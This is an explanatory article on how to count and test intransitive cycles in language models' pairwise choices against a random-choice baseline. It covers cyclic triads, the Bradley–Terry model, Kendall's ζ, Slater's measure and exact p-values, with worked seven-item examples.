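# Measuring intransitive cycles in language-model pairwise choices against a chance baseline

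## What a cycle in pairwise choices is

A pairwise choice is a question that gives a language model two options and requires it to pick one. For example, a runaway car will hit either a male athlete or a male executive, and the model must pick which one to sacrifice. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models questions like this about characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people how self-driving cars should act in such collisions. One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, picked the athlete over the executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored picking the old woman over the athlete.

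Each of these answers is unremarkable on its own, but no ranking of the three people agrees with all of them. Suppose the first person to be sacrificed goes at the top. The first two answers put the athlete above the executive and the executive above the old woman, so the athlete must be above the old woman. But the third answer puts the old woman above the athlete. Choices that loop back like this form a cycle.

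Researchers commonly write that a model "prefers" one option to another. Chawla and colleagues use the word to mean only that the model's behaviour looks as if a preference order had generated it, which makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

### Transitivity, tournaments and triads

A set of choices is transitive if, whenever X is chosen over Y and Y over Z, X is also chosen over Z. To test a model for transitivity, researchers usually ask it to choose between the items in every possible pair. The resulting set of choices, with one winner per pair, is called a tournament. A tournament on seven items contains 21 choices.

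A triad is any three items of a tournament and the three results between them. It is cyclic if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or if all three results are reversed. In every other triad, one item beats both others and one loses to both, so the three can be ranked. The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced cyclic triads, which they called "circular triads", to check the reliability of judges in paired-comparison experiments. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) keep that name in *Can LLMs Rank?*, while *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses "directed 3-cycle".

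A tournament without cyclic triads has exactly one ranking that agrees with all its results. Let T be an item with the most wins. If another item S beat T, S would also have to beat every item that T beats, because if T beat some item U and U beat S, then S, T and U would form a cyclic triad. S would then have more wins than T, which is impossible because T has the most. So no item beats T, and T must be ranked first. The remaining items also have no cyclic triads, so the same argument finds the item for second place, and so on to the bottom. No other ranking agrees with all the results, because it would put at least one pair of items in the opposite order and so contradict the result for that pair.

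A tournament with no cyclic triads has no cycles at all, so there is no need to search for longer cycles separately. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens a cycle of any length until a cyclic triad appears. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only reasons of simplicity and convenience for treating triads as the units to count. The argument above gives a better reason, at least for detecting inconsistency.

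### A choice is a draw from probabilities

A tournament requires one winner per pair, but a language model does not directly provide one. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then picks one token as the next piece of the answer. The same question can therefore yield "athlete" one time and "executive" the next. The answers follow a choice probability, which is the probability that the model picks one given item over another when asked under fixed conditions.

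One way to estimate a choice probability is to ask the model the same question many times and take the share of answers that pick each option. If a model picks the athlete in 70 answers out of 100, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of nearly five percentage points. The estimate is coarse when there are few repetitions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* has each judge compare each pair three times, so a win rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Chawla and colleagues sampled each pair repeatedly in four wordings and both orders of presentation, and discarded answers that named neither option. Pooling over wordings and orders in this way averages several choice probabilities, which can create a cycle that none of the individual wordings and orders has, or hide one that they do have.

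The other way is to read the probabilities before any sampling. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave models two morally bad situations, numbered 1 and 2, and asked for only the number of the worse one, so the choice is a single token. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.38, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two, 0.98, gives a choice probability of about 0.61 for the first situation. In all five models they tested, the two tokens together had more than 98% of the probability on average, so the division changed little.

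Reading the probabilities removes sampling error, since the same prompt returns the same values each time. But the method requires access to the token probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude, and it requires the model to answer at once, without reasoning first. Models that reason before answering can reach different conclusions, so these probabilities may be a poor guide to what the same model would answer after some thought.

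The natural winner of a pair is the item the model chooses with probability above one half. A researcher can instead record a single answer per pair, which takes less compute. But single answers are sampled, so a tournament built from them can contain a cycle by chance even when one built from the exact probabilities has none.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most work on rankings from pairwise choices assumes that a single score per item lies behind the probabilities. The usual form of the assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If item A has score *a* and item B has score *b*, the model sets

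P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, because their scores differ by 1. It picks B over C with the same probability. The scores of A and C differ by 2, so it picks A over C with a higher probability, about 0.88. If two items have equal scores, the model picks each with probability one half. Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are now common on language-model leaderboards, use the same formula on a different scale.

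Under this formula, the item with the higher score always has a choice probability above one half. A cycle in the probabilities would need scores where *a* is greater than *b*, *b* is greater than *c* and *c* is greater than *a*, which is impossible. Fitting the formula to cyclic choices still produces scores and a ranking, but the ranking doesn't show that the formula fits poorly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative called the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score and can represent cycles.

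### Why anyone measures cycles

Developers often have one language model judge the output of others by comparing them in pairs, which *Who can we trust?* (2026) says tends to be more stable and closer to human judgment than absolute scoring. AlpacaEval, a popular test of how well models follow instructions, compares every model with one fixed baseline model and ranks them by their win rates against it. Suppose the judge's choices form a cycle, in which it favours A over B, B over C and C over A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A even though the judge favours A over B. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. The rankings changed even without an outright cycle in the models'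 average win rates, because smaller inconsistencies were enough to alter the order. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won against Claude-3-Opus at a rate of 0.68, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won against Claude-3-Opus at 0.68, but its rate was 0.72. The order matters more when the judge is ranking people. Pokharel and colleagues study models as judges of who should get emergency housing and whom a hospital should treat first, and they point out that when a judge's choices contain many cycles, a person's rank depends on how the ranking method arbitrarily resolves them.

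Other researchers measure cycles to find out whether a model has coherent preferences or values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. If a chooser can compare any two outcomes and its choices are transitive, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that a preferred outcome always has the higher number. A cycle makes that impossible. *Utility Engineering* cites the rarity of cycles in the largest models as part of the evidence that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests transitivity as one of the axioms of economic choice, by checking whether a third choice confirms the ranking implied by the first two. Wasson and colleagues apply the condition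 to morals. They argue that if no ranking fits a model's choices, there is no warrant for claiming that the model weighs one moral value against another. They add that finding a ranking that fits would not establish the claim, since a process with no moral content could also produce one.

Decision theorists have an older reason to worry about cycles, called the money-pump argument. An agent that holds A and strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap A for C, then a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to swap B for A. It then has A back but less money, and would make the same trades again.

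### Four explanations for an observed cycle

The money pump works only on an agent that, in every swap, has a strict and lasting preference for what it gets over what it gives up. A cycle in recorded choices may occur without such preferences, so a measurement has to distinguish between four explanations for the cycle.

The simplest explanation for a cycle is random error. If items A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each pair is compared once, the chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The cycle in the other direction is equally likely, so a chooser with one fixed ranking produces a cyclic triad from these items about 13 times in 100, compared with 25 times in 100 for a chooser that flips a fair coin for every pair.

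Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. It can produce a cycle even when a model has no preference among the items. For example, if a model always picks the option shown first, and three prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A, its choices form a cycle. Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributed to the cycles of both judges they tested, but some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles remained even where reversing the order left every verdict unchanged.

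A mix of several rankings can also produce a cycle, without any error or bias. Suppose a model compares essays on accuracy, clarity or brevity, picking one criterion at random for each question. It ranks the essays A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so each of these choices has a probability of 2/3. Each answer follows a consistent ranking, but the choice probabilities form a cycle that more sampling will not remove. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century, and Chawla and colleagues propose that something like it accounts for many of the cycles in language models.

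The remaining explanation is a stable cyclic preference. Suppose the model always considers all three criteria and picks the essay that is better on two of them. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A with certainty. A blend of rankings could not produce all three choices with certainty, because every ranking contradicts at least one of them. Such a judge is perfectly repeatable, and Pokharel and colleagues accordingly treat consistency within one round of comparisons and agreement between rounds as separate properties. Wasson and colleagues report a case that may belong here. They had GPT-5.2 compare a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general who says in public that he would never buy an American product. Its choices violated transitivity in both orders of presentation, and so did those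 of DeepSeek V3.2. The probabilities came directly from the answer tokens, so random sampling cannot be the cause. Position bias is a less likely cause because the violation appeared in both orders, which leaves a blend of rankings and a stable cyclic preference as the main candidates.

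## Counting cycles in a complete round-robin

Suppose a model chooses one item from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven items, A to G. Its choices follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F, G, except that it picks G over B. This exception reduces B's wins from five to four and increases G's from zero to one, so the win totals from A to G are 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

This one result creates four cyclic triads. B beats C, C beats G and G beats B, and the same happens with D, E or F in place of C. No other triad is cyclic, because the ranking agrees with every result except G over B. The triad cycle rate, which Pokharel and colleagues call the inconsistency rate, is the fraction of triads that are cyclic. Seven items form 35 triads, so the rate is 4/35, or 11.4%. This is also the probability that three items picked at random form a cycle.

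Researchers with many tournaments, such as one for each question they give a judge, can also report the tournament cycle rate, the share of tournaments that contain at least one cycle. This rate measures how often a full set of choices fails to produce a ranking. It can differ greatly from the triad cycle rate. Suppose 100 tournaments of seven items contain 100 cyclic triads in total. The triad cycle rate is 100/3,500, or 2.9%. The tournament cycle rate is 100% if each tournament has one cyclic triad, but 10% if ten tournaments have ten each. The tournament cycle rate also tends to rise with the number of items, because adding an item can create a cycle but cannot remove one.

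### Which items take part in cycles

Neither rate requires a search for cycles of four or more items, because a tournament with any cycle also has a cyclic triad. Every item on a cycle belongs to at least one cyclic triad, so the triads are also enough to identify the items involved.

To see why, take any item X on a long cycle and follow the cycle from X. X beats the first item after it, and the last item before the cycle returns to X beats X. Somewhere between them, the cycle must step from an item that X beats to an item that beats X. Those two items and X form a cyclic triad. In the seven-item example, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, E beats F, F beats G and G beats B, which is a cycle of six items. Starting from D, this step is from G to B, which gives the triad in which D beats G, G beats B and B beats D.

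### The count from win totals

The number of cyclic triads can be calculated from each item's number of wins, without inspecting every triad, of which a hundred items form 161,700. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) credits the formula to Kendall and Babington Smith's *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940).

The formula works by counting the triads that are not cyclic. Each of these has exactly one item that beats the other two. If an item has *s* wins, it plays this role once for every pair of items that it beats, and there are *s*(*s* − 1)/2 such pairs. It doesn't matter which item of the pair beats the other, since a triad in which one item wins twice cannot be cyclic. Adding up these pairs for all the items therefore counts every non-cyclic triad once. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the result is

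cyclic triads = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s, 2),

where the sum runs over the win totals of all n items.

In the example, A beats six items, which form 15 pairs. B and C each beat four items, which form six pairs. D contributes three pairs, E one, and F and G none, because each has only one win. The total is 15 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 31, which leaves 35 − 31 = 4 cyclic triads, as before. Counting pairs of losses gives the same total, since each non-cyclic triad also has exactly one item that loses to both others. The losses from A to G are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, which form 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 10 + 10 = 31 pairs.

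Win totals alone don't determine the number of longer cycles. Beineke and Harary (1965), in *The Maximum Number of Strongly Connected Subtournaments*, drew two tournaments of five items with the same win totals (3, 3, 2, 1 and 1). The formula gives three cyclic triads for both, but one has two cycles of length four and the other has three.

### The largest possible count and ζ

Four cyclic triads out of 35 may sound like few, but a tournament of seven items cannot have 35. The number of cyclic triads is largest when Σ C(s, 2) is smallest, which happens when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. If n is odd, every item can have (n − 1)/2 wins. If n is even, half the items have n/2 wins and the other half have one fewer. Putting these totals into the formula gives a maximum of

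n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n, and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n.

Seven items can form at most 14 cyclic triads. This happens, for example, when the items are placed in a circle and each beats the next three clockwise. Every item then has three wins, so 7 × 3 = 21 of the 35 triads are non-cyclic and the other 14 are cyclic. Kułakowski (2017) points out in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* that the maximum for four items is two of the four triads. Kendall and Babington Smith found the general result, and Beineke and Harary remarked that scholars in various fields had often rediscovered it.

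Kendall and Babington Smith used the maximum to define the coefficient of consistency, written ζ (the Greek letter zeta):

ζ = 1 − (cyclic triads) / (largest possible number of cyclic triads).

ζ is 1 for a tournament with no cycles and 0 for one with as many cyclic triads as possible. In the example, ζ is 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. This differs from the share of triads that are consistent, which is 31/35, or 89%.

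The gap between the two figures depends on the number of items. Pokharel and colleagues rewrite the coefficient as

ζ = 1 − r × C(n, 3)/T_max,

where r is the triad cycle rate and T_max is the largest possible number of cyclic triads. The ratio C(n, 3)/T_max is 1 for three items, 2.5 for seven and about 3.9 for 100, and it approaches 4 as n grows. A triad cycle rate of 11.4% therefore gives a ζ of 0.71 with seven items but only 0.56 with 100. Two judges who produce cyclic triads at the same rate can seem to differ in consistency just because one compared more items.

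The triad cycle rate is safer for comparing tournaments of different sizes. *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies* (Shizuka and McDonald, 2012), a study of dominance in animal groups, recommends a measure based on the share of transitive triads, partly because its value under random choice is the same for every group size. When all the tournaments have the same number of items, ζ and the triad cycle rate rank them in the same order of consistency.

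### Why a distant upset creates more cycles

The example has four cyclic triads because four items rank between B and G. Each of them loses to B and beats G, so each completes a cycle when G beats B. In general, if a tournament follows a ranking except for one upset between items k places apart, it has k − 1 cyclic triads. An upset between A and G would create five. An upset between neighbours, such as C beating B, creates none, because the results then agree with a ranking that has B and C swapped.

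The win totals give a rule for tournaments that already contain cycles. Suppose the winner of a pair has w wins and the loser has l. Reversing the result takes a win from the first item, which lowers the number of non-cyclic triads by w − 1. It gives a win to the second item, which raises the number by l. The number of cyclic triads therefore changes by

w − l − 1.

In the perfect ranking, B has five wins and G has none, so reversing their result adds 5 − 0 − 1 = 4 cyclic triads. If two items have the same number of wins, reversing their result removes one cyclic triad. *Landau's Theorem Revisited Again* (2015) works out this case.

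A list of cyclic triads can therefore make a single odd answer look like a widespread problem. A researcher who finds the four cycles in the example should count how many of them include each result. G over B appears in all four, while each of the other eight results in these cycles, such as B over C, appears in only one, so G against B is the obvious pair to ask the model about again.

Triads that share a pair are not independent observations, so the usual standard error for a proportion can be much too small. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyses the case where the items are a random sample from a larger population. If some items tend to take part in more cyclic triads than others, the random variation in the count grows in proportion to n^(5/2). The number of triads grows in proportion to n³, so the error in the triad cycle rate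 shrinks only as 1/√n. Using four times as many items would halve the error, whereas with independent triads it would cut the error to an eighth. The paper also gives a method for computing a confidence interval for ζ, valid when the number of items is large.

### Slater's measure

Slater's measure, *i*, counts results instead of triads. It is the smallest number of results that any ranking of the items must contradict, which is also the smallest number that must be reversed to remove all the cycles. In the example, *i* is 1 because reversing G over B removes every cycle.

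For three items the two approaches agree, since *i* is 1 if the triad is cyclic and 0 if it is not. With four or more items, they can give different counts. For example, if D beats A in an otherwise perfect ranking of A, B, C and D, there are two cyclic triads but only one result to reverse.

Slater's measure matches the intuition that the seven-item example contains one mistake. It also gives a ranking, which Slater called a nearest adjoining order, though this ranking may not be unique. A cyclic triad in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has three such rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), each of which contradicts one result. The seven-item example has only one, the ranking from A to G, because no other single reversal removes all four cycles.

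The drawback is that *i* can take a lot of computation to find. Slater found it by checking every possible order of the items. Seven items have 5,040 orders, which a computer can check easily, but 20 items have more than two billion billion. A lower bound is easier to get. If a tournament has several cycles and no two of them share a result, each cycle needs its own reversal, so *i* is at least the number of those cycles.

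### Groups of items that cycles link together

Cycles can also be measured by how much of the ranking they leave unsettled. Two items belong to the same strongly connected component if a chain of wins leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back. Items in different components have a clear order, because every item in the higher component beats every item in the lower one. Within a component of three or more items, any ranking of the items contradicts at least one result.

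In the example, A forms one group and the other six items form the second. The single upset therefore leaves first place clear but puts the order of the other six in question. This grouping gives a very different impression from Slater's measure, and arguably exaggerates the disorder, since C, D, E and F are in perfect order among themselves.

The win totals also identify the groups. When the items are listed from most wins to fewest, the first k items beat all the others exactly when their wins add up to C(k, 2) + k(n − k), which is one win for each pair among them plus one for each pair they form with an item outside. A has 6 wins, and the formula gives 6 for k = 1, so A is a group by itself. The first two items have 10 wins, one short of the required 11, so no group ends at B. The totals for the first three, four, five and six items are also one short, so B to G form a single group.

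*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of answers that belong to a group with a cycle. The language model Qwen2.5-Max compared answers to AlpacaEval questions, with each question treated separately, and the share was 68%. A triad cycle rate that high is impossible in a tournament of four or more items, so the figure isn't comparable with triad cycle rates from other studies. In the seven-item example, the same calculation gives 6/7, or 86%, while the triad cycle rate is 11.4%. Yu and colleagues also linked two answers in both directions when the verdict changed with the order of presentation, which can make the groups larger.

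### How the measures disagree

The table compares the example with three other tournaments of seven items. Each follows the ranking from A to G except for the results in the first column.

| Exceptions | Cyclic triads | Triad cycle rate | ζ | Slater's measure | Largest linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G beats B | 4 | 11.4% | 0.71 | 1 | 6 items |
| C beats A, F beats D | 2 | 5.7% | 0.86 | 2 | 3 items |
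| G beats A | 5 | 14.3% | 0.64 | 1 | 7 items |
| D beats A, G beats D | 5 | 14.3% | 0.64 | 2 | 7 items |

The second tournament has twice as many upsets as the first but half as many cyclic triads, because both of its upsets are between items only two places apart. Which tournament is less consistent depends on the purpose. Slater's measure is better for finding how many answers to doubt, and the triad cycle rate is better for finding how often three options have no best one.

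The last two tournaments have identical win totals (5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1), yet one needs a single reversal and the other needs two. They differ only in the direction of one cycle. In the last tournament, A beats G, G beats D and D beats A. Reversing these three results gives the third tournament and leaves every win total unchanged, since each of the three items loses one win and gains another. *The Power of the Score Sequence of a Tournament* (2026) proves that win totals determine exactly those properties that stay the same when cycles are reversed. These include the number of cyclic triads and the membership of the linked groups, but not Slater's measure. If a researcher publishes only win totals, others can therefore check the triad cycle rate and ζ, but not the number of results out of place.

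### Estimating the rate when some pairs are missing

A complete round-robin of 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons, even if each pair is compared only once, so researchers may ask about only some of the pairs. Pokharel and colleagues show how to estimate the triad cycle rate from such a sample. If each pair is sampled independently with probability p, a triad is fully observed, meaning all three of its pairs are sampled, with probability p³. The estimate is the fraction of fully observed triads that are cyclic. Multiplying this fraction by C(n, 3)/T_max and subtracting the result from 1 gives an estimate of ζ.

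The number of usable triads falls quickly as fewer pairs are compared. Of the 161,700 triads among 100 items, about 20,000 are fully observed if half the pairs are compared, but only about 160 if a tenth are.

Dividing by all the triads instead would make the rate too low, because a cyclic triad with a missing result is not counted. With half the pairs, the calculated rate would average an eighth of the true rate. The win-total formula also fails, because missing wins inflate its count of cyclic triads. If the comparison of A and D were missing from the seven-item example, A's recorded total would fall from 6 to 5, and the formula would give nine cyclic triads instead of four. Counting directly gives four cyclic triads among the 30 fully observed ones, or 13.3%.

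That estimate is slightly above the true 11.4%, and the error depends on which pair is missing. If the missing pair is B and G, no cyclic triad remains and the estimate is 0. If it is one of the eight pairs that belong to a single cyclic triad, the estimate is 3/30, or 10%. The remaining 12 pairs all give 13.3%. The average over the 21 possible missing pairs is exactly 4/35, so the method is right on average, but a single estimate from so few items can be far from the true rate.

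Some methods fill each gap with a random result so that the formulas for complete tournaments apply. This adds cycles that the chooser never produced. Suppose seven items are perfectly ranked from A to G, and only the comparison of A and G is missing. Half the time, a coin flip will place G above A and create five cyclic triads. Shizuka and McDonald examined 101 published datasets on animal dominance and found that these methods underestimated how orderly the groups were. Larger groups had more missing pairs, so the random filling could largely explain why earlier researchers had found them less orderly.

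The estimate from fully observed triads relies on pairs being missing at random. Some ranking procedures save comparisons by concentrating on items that seem close in quality. Pokharel and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues found more intransitive choices among such items, so such a sample is likely to overstate the rate for the whole set. If a model tends to refuse questions where its choices would have formed cycles, the estimate will be too low.

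When some pairs are missing, finding no cyclic triads no longer proves that a ranking exists. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but nobody has compared A with C or B with D, the four results form a cycle even though no triad is fully observed.

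## Working out how many cycles random choice produces

The seven-item example has four cyclic triads out of 35. The usual way to judge whether that is low is to compare it with the random-choice baseline, the expected cycle rate for a chooser that has no preferences and flips a fair coin for every pair.

Each of the three pairs in a triad can go either way, so a triad has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. Two of them are cyclic, one where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and one where all three results are reversed. If each choice is a fair coin flip, the eight outcomes are equally likely, so a triad is cyclic with probability 2/8. The expected triad cycle rate is therefore 25% for any number of items, and the expected number of cyclic triads among n items is C(n, 3)/4. For seven items this is 8.75, more than twice the number in the example.

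### How much the count varies

A particular set of coin flips can give more or fewer cycles than the average. The variance of the number of cyclic triads is

3 × C(n, 3)/16.

This is the variance the count would have if all the triads were independent, since an event with probability 1/4 has a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The result is surprising because many triads share a pair.

When the choices are coin flips, learning that one triad is cyclic doesn't change the probability that another is, even if the two share a pair. Take the triads A, B, C and A, B, D, which share the pair A and B. If A beats B, the first triad is cyclic only if B beats C and C beats A, which has probability 1/4. If B beats A, the probability is again 1/4. The same is true of the second triad, whose other two pairs are decided by separate coin flips.

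Under random choice, any two triads are independent, but larger groups of triads are not always independent. For example, four items form four triads, of which at most two can be cyclic. The number of cyclic triads therefore has the same mean and variance as a binomial distribution but is not binomial.

For seven items, the standard deviation is 2.56 cyclic triads, or 7.3 percentage points of the triad cycle rate. The rate's standard deviation falls to 0.7 points for 30 items and 0.1 points for 100. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show that the standard deviation of the count grows in proportion to n^(3/2) for coin flips, but at least in proportion to n² for other choosers, except in trivial cases such as a chooser that never produces a cycle. The formula above is therefore suitable only for testing whether a model's choices could be coin flips.

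### The baseline for whole tournaments

The tournament cycle rate has a very different baseline. Each of the n! possible rankings of n items matches exactly one tournament without cycles, and coin flips make all 2^C(n, 2) tournaments equally likely. The expected tournament cycle rate is therefore

1 − n!/2^C(n, 2).

The table gives this rate along with the other baselines. The last column is a limit that applies to every chooser, random or not.

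| Items | Triads | Average cyclic triads | Tournaments with a cycle | Average ζ | Highest possible triad cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 88.3% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 97.8% | 0.375 | 40% |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 99.8% | 0.375 | 40% |
| 10 | 120 | 30 | over 99.99% | 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 30 | 4,060 | 1,015 | over 99.99% | 0.09 | 27.6% |
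| 100 | 161,700 | 40,425 | over 99.99% | 0.03 | 25.8% |

Interpreting the share of tournaments that contain a cycle requires knowing the number of items. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on sets of seven moral violations, and 24 of the 60 resulting tournaments (40%) had a cycle. With three items, that would be a higher rate than coin flips produce. With seven, it is far lower, because coin flips produce a tournament without cycles only about once in 416 attempts. The expected number of such tournaments among 60 is therefore 0.14, compared with the 36 that the models produced.

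The baseline applies even though these winners came from token probabilities, without sampling. In this case, it describes a model whose winner in each pair is arbitrary but fixed, as if decided by a single coin flip.

Raw counts of cyclic triads are just as hard to compare. Five items can form at most five cyclic triads, and only 2.3% of random five-item tournaments have that many. With seven items, five is somewhat below the random average. With ten items, five is strong evidence of consistency, since only about one random tournament in 59,000 has five or fewer.

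### Why ζ is not zero at chance

It is tempting to read a ζ of 0 as random choice and anything above 0 as a sign of consistency. But ζ is 0 only when a tournament has as many cyclic triads as possible, and coin flips usually produce fewer. Putting a triad cycle rate of 1/4 into the formula that Pokharel and colleagues give for ζ shows that its average under coin flips is

3/(n + 1) for odd n, and 3/(n + 2) for even n.

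For seven items the average is 0.375, so the example's ζ of 0.71 is a smaller achievement than it seems.

One of the oldest datasets in the field shows how easily ζ misleads without a chance baseline. Kendall and Babington Smith's 1940 paper includes a dog's choices between pairs of six foods. *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the documentation for an R function that counts cycles, uses these choices as its example. They contain five cyclic triads, which gives a ζ of 1 − 5/8, or 0.375, and a comment beside the example reads "moderate consistency". Yet five is exactly the average for coin flips with six items, and 51% of random tournaments have five or fewer. The dog may still have had preferences, since four of the five cycles include its choice of apple over meat. Without that choice, it would have had a single cyclic triad, which is rare under coin flips.

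### Why large tournaments can hardly be worse than chance

The highest possible triad cycle rate falls towards 25% as the number of items grows, from 40% for seven items to 25.8% for 100. The rate is highest when the items share the wins evenly. When each item has 99 opponents, coin flips already give most items wins in close to half their comparisons, so the wins can't become much more even.

A triad cycle rate near 25% in a large tournament doesn't show that the choices are random. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a tournament based on rock, paper, scissors. Each item is assigned at random to one of the three groups. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and a coin flip decides between two items from the same group. A triad has one item from each group 2/9 of the time, and it is then always a cycle. All three items come from the same group 1/9 of the time, and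 they then form a cycle with probability 1/4. The remaining triads, with two items from one group and one from another, are never cyclic. The triad cycle rate is therefore 2/9 + 1/36, or exactly 25%, even though a fixed rule decides most of the results.

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya suggest counting patterns among four items instead of three to tell such a tournament from coin flips. Coin flips produce a perfect ranking of four items 37.5% of the time. In a large tournament, only choices that resemble coin flips can match that share. In the rock, paper, scissors tournament, the share is about 46%.

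### Exact probabilities for small sets

To judge whether a particular result could be luck, a researcher needs to know not just the average but also the probability that coin flips would produce at most as many cyclic triads as the model did. Statisticians call this probability a p-value, and by convention they treat a result as significant evidence against chance if its p-value is below 5%.

Kendall and Babington Smith counted every tournament for sets of up to seven items, and later authors extended the counts to 15. *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* (Harris and McShane, 2024) reproduces the counts for up to seven items. For five items, the 1,024 possible tournaments divide as follows.

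| Cyclic triads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments | 120 | 120 | 240 | 240 | 280 | 24 |
| Share | 11.7% | 11.7% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 27.3% | 2.3% |

With five items, random choice most often produces four cycles, although the average is 2.5. It produces no cycles in 11.7% of tournaments. Five items are therefore too few to show at the 5% level that a model produces fewer cycles than random choice, even if its choices contain none.

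With six items, the probability that random choices produce no cycles falls to 2.2%. Six is therefore the smallest number of items for which a single tournament can be significant. Even then, it must have no cyclic triads, because 5.1% of random tournaments have one or none. The table shows how quickly the allowed number of cyclic triads rises with the number of items. Each count is the highest that is still significant, with its p-value in brackets.

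| Items | Cyclic triads allowed at 5% | Cyclic triads allowed at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none possible | none possible |
| 6 | 0 (2.2%) | none possible |
| 7 | 3 (3.3%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| 8 | 7 (3.7%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| 9 | 13 (4.5%) | 9 (0.7%) |

Harris and McShane also give formulas for the number of tournaments with 0 to 14 cyclic triads, for any number of items. For example, if a tournament has exactly one cyclic triad, its three items must be next to each other in an otherwise perfect ranking, since any item between them would belong to further cycles. There are n! rankings and n − 2 positions for the three items, but this counts each tournament three times because the cycle can start from any of its items. The number of tournaments is therefore n!(n − 2)/3, or 8,400 for seven items. The formulas become long as the number of cyclic triads grows, and Harris and McShane stop at 14 because the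 next ones would require listing tournaments by brute force.

### Is the seven-item example better than chance?

Of the 2,097,152 possible tournaments of seven items, 144,480 have four or fewer cyclic triads. The p-value of the example is therefore 6.9%, so a researcher who uses the 5% threshold could not rule out random choice, even though changing one answer would make the choices a perfect ranking.

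The other measures lead to different conclusions about the same choices. Slater's measure, the smallest number of results that must be reversed to remove all cycles, is 1 for the example. Slater treated its chance distribution separately from that of cyclic triads, and it is easy to work out for a value this small. No reversal is needed in 5,040 tournaments. Another 8,400 have a single cyclic triad, which one reversal removes. The other tournaments that need only one reversal come from upsets between items at least three places apart in a ranking. A ranking of seven has ten such pairs, which gives 5,040 × 10 = 50,400 tournaments. In total, 63,840 tournaments, or 3.0% of all tournaments, need at most one reversal, so the example is significant by this measure.

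The largest group of items linked by cycles in the example contains six of the seven items, which looks ordinary for coin flips. Cycles link all seven items in 1,677,488 of the possible tournaments, or 80%, according to *Triangular array read by rows* (2022), an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In the other 20%, the largest group has six or fewer items, so the p-value is 20%. Because coin flips usually link all the items, this measure has little power to detect consistency unless the choices are almost perfectly consistent. The share of items in any group with a cycle has a similar problem, since it averages about 96% for seven items under coin flips, compared with 86% in the example.

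A researcher who calculates all three p-values and reports the lowest will find significance too often. Choosing the measure before collecting the data avoids this. Slater's measure is the natural choice if the suspected alternative to random choice is a ranking with a few isolated mistakes.

### Approximating the p-value

Exact counts are not available for larger sets, so researchers need an approximation. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya credit Moran with proving that, when every choice is a coin flip, the number of cyclic triads approaches a normal distribution as the number of items grows. It does so slowly because the distribution is lopsided, since the count can fall to zero but cannot rise far above its average.

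The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed using a chi-square distribution, which is also lopsided. If *d* is the number of cyclic triads, the test statistic is

χ² = 8/(n − 4) × (C(n, 3)/4 − d) + ν, with ν = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/(n − 4)².

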